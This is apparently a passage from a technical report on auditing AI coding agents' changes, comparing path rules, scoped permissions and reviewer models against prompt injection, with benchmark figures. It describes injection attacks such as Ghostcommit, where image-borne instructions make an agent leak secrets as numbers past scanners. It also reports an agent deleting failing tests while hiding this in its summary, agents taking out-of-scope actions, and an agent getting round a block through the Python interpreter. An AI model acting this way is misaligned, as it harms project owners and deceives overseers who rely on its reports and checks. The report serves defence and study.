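Goel and colleagues also tried to automate the hunk-by-hunk comparison. In one version, each model had to justify every hunk of its own diff and drop those it could not justify. This found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and 65.7% of what the models dropped was unneeded. In the other, a program undid each block and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. This found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but only 46.3% of what the program removed was unneeded, and about one patch in nine no longer solved the task. A reviewer could use either method to find changes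 to question, but neither is accurate enough to clean up a diff unsupervised. These tests involved no attacker, and an agent that has followed a planted instruction might well justify the changes it made as a result.

Telling the agent its limits in advance helps prevent actions nobody requested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that measured how often four agent products took such actions in about 7,500 runs across 500 harmless tasks. Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt explicitly stated the authorised scope and 17.1% when it did not. The survey interprets this as the agent responding to the scope statement rather than working out the limits from the task. A maintainer who has already written down an expected set of changes could therefore paste it into the request in seconds. The benchmark covers only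 overeager actions, so it provides little evidence about whether a scope statement would stop the agent from following instructions in a poisoned issue.

### When the agent's summary leaves something out

A reviewer short of time may compare the task with the agent's summary instead of with the diff, but the summary can leave out important changes. An audit in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a case much like the time-zone example. An agent fixed a date-parsing bug, but also reformatted the whole parser file, renamed three internal functions, added a time-zone setting to the team's build configuration and deleted two failing tests from another file. Its summary mentioned the fix, the tidying and the build setting, and reported that all tests now passed, but did not mention that they passed because it had deleted the failing ones.

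In its summary, the agent disclosed the edits that a reviewer might have tolerated but omitted the one rated most serious in that audit. Someone comparing the summary with the request would have found some harmless scope creep and perhaps stopped there.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often this sort of mismatch occurs. They scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents on three signals: whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its language fits the type of task. They classed 406, or 1.7%, as seriously inconsistent, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

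They also classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change the agent had not made, which wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't hide any changes in the diff. Omitting significant changes matters more here. This fault accounted for 22.0% overall and 40.5% among refactoring tasks, where an agent reorganises code without meaning to alter what it does.

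The 1.7% could easily be too low. In a hand-labelled sample of 600, the score found only 54.8% of the inconsistent descriptions, and 74.2% of those it marked were inconsistent. The score would also probably miss small edits. A pull request described as "add Spanish and French" that changes one address in a lockfile would probably score well, because its length, file types and language all fit. Gong and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 28.3% of the seriously inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, but this doesn't show that reviewers catch hidden edits. Many of the rejected descriptions belonged to work that the agent had never finished, and Copilot, which accounted for most of these cases, mainly claimed changes it had not made.

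OWASP tells reviewers not to approve an agent's pull request based on its description, and to review every changed file individually. The description can still help an auditor prioritize the hunks that the task doesn't explain, since any that the agent failed to mention should be at the top of the list.

### Ghostcommit and the file that the developer asked for

All these comparisons depend on a harmful edit being somewhere it does not belong. In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, published a demonstration called Ghostcommit in which the harmful edit was in the expected place. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how the agent read an AGENTS.md file that referred to an image, then followed instructions in the image during a later, unrelated task. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the agent wrote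 the project's secrets as numbers into the new file that the developer had requested, and the secret scanners, which search code for passwords and access keys, did not flag them.

The expected set doesn't help with that later diff. The request calls for the new file, so no unexpected files remain after the expected ones are subtracted. The agent only read the file that held the secrets, and a diff doesn't show which files were read. Even the agent's description could be accurate, since it did create what the developer wanted.

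The comparison is more likely to work one step earlier, when the image and the file that refers to it enter the project. If they arrive in a pull request about something else, both fall outside the expected set of files, and a reviewer should ask what they are for. But someone also has to look inside the image, and NSFOCUS quotes the researchers as saying that nobody does. Once a maintainer merges the two files, they become part of the "before" snapshot for every later task, so later comparisons won't show them.

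Ghostcommit, like the Trail of Bits lockfile, is a proof of concept and does not measure how often such an attack would succeed. It shows that a diff can pass even a perfect comparison of files and still expose the project's secrets.

### Checking what the lines do

After Ghostcommit, an auditor also needs checks on what a hunk does, regardless of where it is. Deleted tests are the easiest to find, because a program can list the tests in both snapshots and report any that are missing from the later one. OWASP recommends this check for agents' pull requests, and another that reports a drop in the number of assertions, the statements in a test that specify the correct result.

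Counting assertions does not reveal whether one has been weakened. OWASP's example is a test that once required a particular value and now requires only some value. The number of assertions is unchanged, but the test will pass with almost any answer. In the date fix, a test that once required 3 March might now accept any date. A reviewer can find this by reading the changed assertions or by running the old tests from the first snapshot against the new code. SWE-bench does something similar when it restores the original test files before grading a patch, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. An old test may fail because the maintainer wanted the behaviour to change, but then the change should be stated in the request.

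New network calls are also fairly easy to search for. A program can compare the web addresses and networking functions in the two snapshots and report the additions. For build and deployment files in particular, OWASP would flag any change that adds network access, downloads something or runs a shell command. The download command in the example's workflow does all three. For the lockfile, a useful check is whether a new address is on the same server as the project's other packages. Some tasks need a new connection, for instance to a payment service, and the auditor then has to check that the address belongs to the right company.

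Ghostcommit adds a check for unexplained constants, which are numbers or text written directly into the code with no evident source. A reviewer who finds 3600 in src/dates.py can recognise it as the number of seconds in an hour. A list of several hundred numbers in the same file needs a source, such as a published table or a script that generates it, and the reviewer should compare the list with the table or rerun the script. This check is the least precise of the four. It will flag a lot of honest work, because time-zone offsets, test data and colour values are all lists of numbers. A reviewer who doesn't know what the values should be may also approve a list that should be rejected.

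## The view that fixed rules should protect certain files

Working out what a changed line is for takes judgement, and both people and models get it wrong. Supporters of fixed rules don't want to rely on judgement for the files where a mistake would do the most harm. They list in advance which files an agent may not change without explicit approval, and a program checks the path of every changed file against the list.

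The program's decision depends only on the file's path. It doesn't read the issue, so nothing a stranger writes there can affect its decision about a new command in the build workflow. It also gives the same answer every time, which isn't guaranteed with defences that rely on a model. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five such defences on the same proposed actions more than once, and the defences repeated only 91% to 98% of their verdicts. A path rule also interrupts people over only a few files.

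Fixed rules protect files only if the agent can't change the rules. Fei and colleagues showed that answering a permission prompt in Claude Code could delete a rule, so the rules should be kept where neither the agent nor its prompts can reach them.

### Which files deserve a rule

Fixed rules should protect some files because computers act on them automatically. The build system runs a CI workflow when the code changes, and a package manager may run scripts while it installs a package. An edit to such a file can do harm before anyone starts the program. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the task of repairing a project's locked dependencies. Installing the packages ran a script that sent data to a stand-in for an attacker's server. When Claude Code had network access, it triggered the script in all ten trials.

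Rules should also protect files that influence later sessions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, planted the same unwanted request in five kinds of place. When all the agents on a task shared one set of permissions, they carried out the request in 11 of 15 runs if it was in AGENTS.md and in 4 to 7 of 15 for each of the other places. Editor settings can be just as dangerous. In a 2025 flaw in the Cursor editor, injected text led the agent to create a configuration file that let the attacker run commands on the user's machine.

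GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* contains one of the more complete lists of such files. It covers these groups:

| Kind of file | Examples | What a bad edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build workflows and repository settings | Everything in .github/ | Run commands in the build system, perhaps with its secrets |
| Git hooks | .githooks/, .husky/ | Run commands on a developer's machine during ordinary Git work |
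| Package manifests and lockfiles | package.json, pyproject.toml, uv.lock | Install a doctored package or run a script |
| Agent instructions | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .agents/ | Steer later sessions |
| Editor settings | .cursor/, .vscode/ | Change the rules or commands that an editor loads |
| Documentation that agents often load | README.md, CONTRIBUTING.md | Steer later sessions less directly |
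| Review rules | CODEOWNERS | Change who must approve later edits |

The first group has no sharp boundary. The build system also runs src/dates.py whenever it runs the tests, and a rule for every file that runs would cover the whole project. Practical lists therefore focus on files that control which commands run or which instructions an agent loads.

### Code owners and writable directories

The CODEOWNERS file sets rules on paths by assigning path patterns to people or teams. GitHub asks them to review any pull request that changes a matching file, and a project can also block the merge until an owner approves it. For example, a team could give .github/ to its security staff and leave src/ to everyone. The rule takes effect at the merge, so it doesn't stop an agent from editing the file or running it on the user's machine beforehand. It also depends on the owner reading the diff.

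Many harnesses can limit which directories an agent may write to. Codex, for example, has a setting that lets the agent edit only files in the project. This protects the user's other files, but it can't allow edits to src/dates.py while blocking edits to the build workflow, because both are inside the project.

The directory restriction doesn't always work, either. Zhu and colleagues wrote four tasks in which planted text called for writing or deleting files outside the permitted directories. In the four agents where they could switch the restriction on and off, turning it on cut the average attack success rate from 95.0% to 46.9%. The rate fell to zero in Codex and in gptme, an open-source agent, but stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell only from 92.5% to 90% in Qwen Code. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, where the restriction is always on, had rates of 95% and 90%.

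Zhu and colleagues don't explain these failures agent by agent, but another of their tasks shows how an agent can get around a rule. When Qwen Code's harness blocked an unauthorised program, the agent ran it through the Python interpreter, which it was allowed to use. A limit that covers only the file-editing tool would have the same weakness, because a script can also write files. All the trials used one model, GLM-5.2, so the rates could differ with other models.

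### How GitHub Agentic Workflows checks a patch

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub's build system, avoids that weakness by checking which files the agent's commits change, regardless of which tool changed them.

GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't. The agent works in its own container and can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. It can only leave requests in a buffer, such as one to open a pull request. After the agent exits, separate steps check the requests and pass on those that meet the rules.

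For a code change, the agent's commits become a patch, a file that records every change since the agent started. A separate job with its own permissions applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request, by default as a draft. Three lists of path patterns control what gets that far:

- allowed-files, if the maintainer sets it, is the complete list of files the patch may touch. The job refuses a patch that contains any other file, even ordinary source code.
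- protected-files covers the groups in the table above and is on by default.
- excluded-files names files to leave out of the patch, such as generated ones.

Excluded files skip the other two checks because Git drops them while creating the patch, so their edits never reach the commit.

The name excluded-files is easy to confuse with the "exclude" option inside protected-files, which has almost the opposite effect. Adding AGENTS.md to excluded-files discards the agent's edits to it, while adding it to the exclude option removes the file's protection, so the edits can go through.

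When a patch touches a protected file, the result depends on the maintainer's policy. Under "blocked", the default in GitHub's documentation as of May 2026, the job rejects the whole patch and reports which files caused the rejection. Under "fallback-to-issue", it opens an issue with a warning and instructions, and a person decides whether to apply the changes. "Allowed" removes the restriction. If another workflow supplies an unrecognised value for the setting, the job treats it as "blocked".

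A patch has to pass two independent checks, one for allowed files and one for protected files, so listing a workflow file in allowed-files doesn't remove its protection. Changing anything in .github/workflows/ also requires a GitHub permission that the build system's ordinary access token can't have.

The job also limits each patch to 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes unless the maintainer raises the limits. The new pull request doesn't start the project's CI by default. GitHub's other defences include a model that checks the agent's output for threats and a filter that limits whose text the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the filter.

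### The date fix under these rules

With the default settings, the date fix never becomes a pull request. The job allows changes to src/dates.py and its test, but the lockfile, the workflow and AGENTS.md are all protected. The rule blocks both harmful edits along with the correct fix. "Fallback-to-issue" would suit this project better, because the maintainer could then review the three files and keep the fix.

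The maintainer could also put the lockfile in excluded-files. Once the other two files were dealt with, the pull request would arrive without the agent's lockfile, and its new test would fail until the maintainer generated a new one.

Excluding the workflow and AGENTS.md as well would let the fix through immediately, but the pull request would then show two clean files and no sign that the agent had tried to add a download command to the build. If a stranger's issue had prompted that command, the next agent could still read the issue.

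An allowed-files list containing only src/ and tests/ would also block the original patch. This list resembles the expected set, but the maintainer writes it into the workflow's settings and it stays the same for every task.

### When the harm is in an ordinary file

Path rules don't prevent harmful changes to files the agent is allowed to edit. The chat-bot request and Ghostcommit both involved changes of this kind. Bouras and colleagues give another example, in which poisoned test output contains an instruction to put a new signing key in src/auth/keys.py. An attacker who supplies that key can forge login tokens. Few lists of sensitive files would include keys.py, because it looks like any other source file.

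Their harness, CapScope, addresses this by setting permissions for each task and each agent. It is designed for systems where one agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to helpers. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then turns this prediction into a fixed limit on permissions. Text that an agent reads later can't raise the limit, though the user could approve an extra permission.

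Each permission is a pair (e, φ). The effect e is reading, writing or running a command, and φ is a test that the details of the action must pass. For writing inside src/, φ(p) is true if the path p still leads into src/ after the harness has resolved any shortcuts in it. The harness carries out an action only if the agent proposing it holds a permission for that effect and the action passes its test. The coordinator can give a helper the permission (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) for which

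φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every possible a.

A helper can therefore have fewer permissions than the ceiling allows, but never more. In the signing-key example, one helper runs the tests and another edits the source. The poisoned output reaches the first helper, which has no write permission, so the harness blocks its attempt to change the key. A single rule for the whole task couldn't withhold write permission, because the repair requires editing src/.

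Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They planted requests for actions that the repairs didn't need and ran 75 trials under each of four sets of rules.

| Rules | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of dangerous paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for each task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
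| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference, but it covered familiar hazards such as SSH keys and the curl command, while the planted requests asked for ordinary-looking actions inside the project. The result shows that a list doesn't protect files that aren't on it. It provides little evidence about how well GitHub's list protects workflows and instruction files.

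CapScope blocked most of the planted actions without making the model less likely to propose them. The model proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness let it through in three. In all three, the planted request was in AGENTS.md. According to Bouras and colleagues, the remaining attacks succeed when a helper has broader permissions than its job needs, or when injected text influences which permissions the coordinator passes on.

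The extra safety more than doubled the mean time, partly because agents kept retrying actions the harness had refused. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the initial prediction omitted permission to edit the source. The experiment used only one model and included no large refactorings or package upgrades, for which predicting permissions would probably be harder.

CapScope resolves only part of the objection. The helper that fixes src/dates.py has to be able to write to that file, and nothing checks what it writes. CapScope also wouldn't stop an agent from copying secrets from a file it is allowed to read to one it is allowed to edit, as happened in Ghostcommit.

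### Why file names are a coarse rule

An agent with permission to change uv.lock can change every address in it. Sharma and colleagues measured the attacks that this kind of broad permission allows, although their agents handled banking, travel, Slack messages and office work rather than code. In one task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment, while an attacker tries to get it to use the same tool to redirect a different payment. A rule based only on the tool's name has to allow both changes or block both.

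Their method, Ajar, doesn't wait for an agent to misbehave. For each of 97 ordinary tasks, it generates tool calls that the task doesn't need and asks the defence whether it would allow them. Each unneeded call c has a weight w(c), from 1 for something like a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score is

leakage = total w(c) of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total w(c) of all unneeded calls.

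Sharma and colleagues tested a rule that allowed each task's tools by name, with no limits on how the agent used them. It had a leakage of 0.355 and would have permitted 99 of 609 planted attacks. A rule that also fixed the exact arguments had a leakage of 0.002 and would have permitted one attack. Nobody could write this rule for a new task, because its contents came from the benchmark's answer key. Even with the answer key, it refused about 9% of the calls that a typical task needed.

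In their standard configurations, the five real defences had leakage scores between 0.08 and 0.30. Claude Code's auto mode had the highest, though it was measured on a somewhat smaller set of calls. Leakage didn't predict how much legitimate work a defence would block. Progent and AC4A had nearly equal leakage, 0.103 and 0.111, but Progent didn't lower the overall task completion rate, while AC4A cut it by 35 percentage points.

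Ajar's figures depend on its own labels for which calls a task needs, and the underlying benchmark could confirm only 27% of them. The figures also don't estimate the leakage of a path rule in a software project. Still, comparing tool names with exact arguments is similar to choosing between a rule for uv.lock and a rule for the addresses inside it. A fixed rule can cover those addresses, for instance by flagging any that point to a server the project doesn't normally use. Such a rule would be as predictable as a path rule, but someone would have to write a version for each lockfile format.

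### When routine work changes a protected file

Adding or upgrading a package normally changes the lockfile, so a rule that flags every lockfile change will mostly flag legitimate changes, and a maintainer who tires of the interruptions may switch it off. That would remove a protection against attacks like the one Trail of Bits demonstrated, which changed uv.lock. GitHub's list includes that file, so the default policy would have refused a patch like that one.

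One answer is to let the agent request a package but have the maintainer exclude the lockfile from its changes. A trusted job then regenerates the lockfile from the package manifest, a much shorter file that names the packages the project needs. The manifest is protected too, so a person reviews one readable line instead of hundreds of addresses. The reviewer must still check that the line names the right package, but the agent no longer chooses where the package comes from.

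This also avoids blocking legitimate work, as blunter rules can. In the dependency task from Zhu and colleagues, cutting off the network stopped the attack on Claude Code completely, but the share of checks on the requested work that passed fell from 96% to 76%, because the agent needed the same network access to install the packages. A trusted job that rebuilds the lockfile can do the legitimate part of the work.

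The exclusion pattern has to match the right files, however. GitHub's example, `**/*.lock`, matches uv.lock but not package-lock.json, which is npm's lockfile.

### Lists that go out of date

New tools bring new configuration files, which an older list of names doesn't include. GitHub partly solves this by protecting every top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. Many tools keep their settings in such directories, so the rule can cover a new editor's settings without an update.

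Fixed rules protect only the files they cover. As of May 2026, GitHub's documented defaults didn't include Makefiles, which hold build commands, or Cargo.toml, the manifest for Rust projects. In the same documentation, the list of instruction files depends partly on which agent runs the workflow, so a team that uses several agents should check that the rules cover every agent's instruction files.

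A maintainer can avoid most of these gaps by listing what the agent may change instead of what it may not. With allowed-files set to src/ and tests/, the job rejects a patch that adds an unfamiliar kind of configuration file at the top of the project. It also rejects a legitimate new file outside those directories until someone adds it to the list. This should seldom matter for an agent that only fixes small bugs, but an agent with more varied work would need the list widened often. Each addition gives a misled agent another place to write.

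## The view that a second model should judge the change

A fixed rule treats a necessary lockfile change and a harmful one alike because both touch the same file. Telling them apart depends on what the user asked for, which a rule written in advance doesn't include. Supporters of a reviewer model therefore argue that the checker has to understand the request. The reviewer can be a different model from the coding agent or a separate call to the same one, as long as its only job is to judge the agent's proposed changes.

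In an example from Anthropic's staff, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. A rule allowing the agent to assign roles would have permitted this, and a rule against assigning roles would also have blocked the read-only access the person wanted. The reviewer model compared the role with the request and blocked the assignment.

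A model also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's tester study, the model's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' fell.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give another reason for using a separate model call. OpenAI optimises its coding agent to finish the user's task, so the agent is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A reviewer that only decides whether an action should run is not under that pressure, and OpenAI can test and improve it separately.

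The idea predates the products that now use it. Task Shield, a research defence from 2024, checked whether each of an agent's tool calls contributed to the user's goals. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit from 2025, used a second model to read the agent's reasoning and compare it with the user's objective. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the comparison with the user's request, but neither now gives its reviewer the agent's private reasoning.

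### Auto mode in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is called the classifier. Suppose the agent working on the date bug wants to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and its earlier engineering article describe what happens:

1. The harness checks the action against the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
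2. The harness approves most file reads and ordinary edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Edits to protected paths, which include .git/, .vscode/ and most of .claude/, do go to it, as do most other actions.
3. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer. This second stage exists to rescue harmless actions that the filter stopped.
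5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

A separate probe scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe leaves the text in place but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request.

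The classifier's rules are written in ordinary English, and Anthropic divides them into four tiers. Hard rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, block an action even if the user asked for it. Soft rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user explicitly asked for that exact action. A request to "force-push this branch" therefore authorises a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

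Anthropic also tells the classifier to judge what an action would do, not just how the command is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script's contents. This addresses workarounds like the one Zhu and colleagues saw in Qwen Code, where the agent ran a forbidden program through the Python interpreter.

Several default rules cover file changes. The classifier should block a commit or push that would make the build system send a secret to a new destination. It should also block the agent from deleting or disabling a test that guards security behaviour, or from pointing a package registry at an unrelated company's server. In the date fix, the classifier could therefore examine the CI workflow when the agent commits it. But the added command only downloads and runs a script, so the classifier would have to infer that the script might send the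 project's secrets elsewhere.

If the agent delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of a user message, so every task looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, checks each of the subagent's actions under the usual rules, and reviews the subagent's work at the end. If the final review raises a concern, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

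### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation (May 2026) describes a reviewer that acts only when the agent asks to go beyond the limits of Codex's sandbox, for example to reach a blocked server or edit a file outside the permitted folders. The harness sends the request to the reviewer instead of to the user. The reviewer, also a Codex agent, returns a decision with a reason.

The second model receives a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

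After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent has to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer assesses it again and can still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

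This saving is large partly because most actions go unreviewed. In the date fix, the reviewer might assess a request to download newer time-zone data, but the edits to the five project files would normally stay inside the sandbox, so the reviewer would not see them.

In OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer, so people had to opt in to Auto-review. OpenAI has since changed the default. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes a release note of 5 August announcing "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models", meaning models good at attacking computer systems.

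### Threat detection in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's reviewer works on the finished patch. GitHub's *Threat Detection*, documentation from April 2026, places it after the coding agent has stopped and before any job with write access opens a pull request. It runs in three steps:

1. A separate job collects the patch, the agent's proposed issues or comments, and the workflow's source, which states what the agent was supposed to do.
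2. A model compares these and gives a yes or no on each of three questions: whether there is a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious code change. It also lists its reasons.
3. If any answer is yes, the workflow fails and GitHub publishes nothing. It also publishes nothing if the check itself breaks down.

For the date fix, this reviewer would receive all five files. It could flag that the download command and the new line in AGENTS.md are unrelated to dates, and its explanation would direct the maintainer to them. Because the verdict covers the whole patch, a rejection would also block the correct fix to src/dates.py.

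The three questions are narrower than asking whether a diff matches its task. If an agent renames functions nobody asked it to touch, the edit is out of scope, but the patch should pass because it doesn't leak a secret or plant anything malicious. The stated purpose may also be too general to rule out much, as in a workflow whose only instruction is "fix the bugs that people report".

By default, GitHub uses the same AI engine for the coding agent and the reviewer, so both could miss the same problems. Maintainers can choose another engine or add conventional tools such as a secret scanner. If a patch is too large to analyse in time, one of GitHub's suggestions is to truncate the content, which would leave part of the diff unread. The documentation gives no error rates, so the evidence on how well reviewer models perform comes from the other two designs.

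### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| Actions | What the figure measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
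| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false positives by a factor of about twenty, but its reasoning also leads it to allow some harmful actions that the filter had stopped. For the overeager actions, the miss rate more than doubles.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure because it comes from real mistakes by a coding agent. It is also the least certain, since it represents about nine misses in a sample of 52, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. All these actions came from inside one company, and somebody had already noticed that each was a problem. Actions that nobody noticed could be harder for a model to catch too.

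Suppose the classifier reviews 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. With 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate, it blocks 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so its precision is 17%. A person reviewing that many false alarms would find it tiring. In auto mode, though, a false positive usually just makes the agent retry once, so low precision is easier to tolerate. The 17 harmful actions the classifier misses are a more serious problem, because no person reviews them before they run.

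The main argument for a reviewer model is that it can understand what the user asked for better than a fixed rule can, but Anthropic's explanation of the misses weakens that argument. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

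Users can help by stating limits. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until a later message lifts the restriction. But it rereads the conversation each time to find the restriction, and in a long session the harness may compress the earlier part, which can remove the user's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. The tester study suggests that few people review that carefully. The classifier had higher recall in that study, but this doesn't supersede the 17% miss rate, because real overeager actions often look more sensible than the study's commands.

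These error rates are also for an older version, which Anthropic tested with Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic is moving much of the review to its own servers.

### Auto-review's results

OpenAI ran its own tests of Auto-review too. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
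| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% refused |
| MonitoringBench (Hard), a test of covert misbehaviour | At least one action refused in 96.1% of cases |

The approval figure comes from requests in March 2026 that users had approved, so the reviewer disagreed with the user about 0.9% of the time. This is close to a false positive rate, but some users may have approved harmful requests by reflex, in which case a few of the reviewer's refusals were correct.

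The two companies' figures don't show that Auto-review misses fewer overeager actions than auto mode. Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents, while OpenAI's 9.7% comes from cases it constructed, and OpenAI doesn't report how many.

For someone auditing file changes, the fall from 99.3% to 90.2% matters more than the higher figure, because data tampering and deletion are the categories closest to a bad edit. Including them multiplies the miss rate by about fourteen. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right for a deleted temporary file, but a changed download address can also look minor, and its effects may only appear later.

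OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. In its own attack tests, it found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. A model deliberately hiding its intentions could also write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

Serious accidents have happened without such a check. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux described OpenAI's investigation of a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. He said this most commonly happened in Full Access mode, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off (quoted in Willison, 2026). It's unclear from his account how many of the deletions Auto-review would have stopped.

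### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week test of auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether its repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

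The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The second figure is small but applies to many more attacks. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch six of those and miss about two of the other 88, leaving roughly eight misses. Anthropic reports an overall fall from 12% to 7%, which is close to this estimate.

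The unseen attacks make this better evidence than a retest on the same examples. But the 7% figure also includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions too. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

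| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| The same models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero is very weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If each of the three faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The difference was much larger in Codex, where successful attacks fell by more than two-thirds, from about 137 to 42, when Auto-review mode was on. That mode also restores the sandbox, which may account for part of the reduction.

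The comparison between the companies also needs caution. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it. Someone attacking a current model would adapt the attacks to it. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. It also measured harmful actions in general, not bad edits to code. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

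In August 2026, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, reported that he had got past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on tasks other than coding, and auto mode had the highest leakage.

### What the reviewer should be allowed to read

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for an action, for instance by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It also withholds tool results, because outside content enters the session through them. The classifier can often judge an action without seeing these results. Sending secrets to an outside address, for example, is unauthorised whatever prompted it.

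This prevents text in an issue or web page from reaching the classifier directly, but it could still get there indirectly. The classifier reads the agent's commands and edits, and a misled agent could copy a stranger's words into one of them. It also reads CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code. Anthropic ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a repository could otherwise come with its own exceptions. But CLAUDE.md is often in the repository too, and a bad line there would reach both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic's example is a line that makes both more careful, and it's unclear how far another line could make the classifier less careful.

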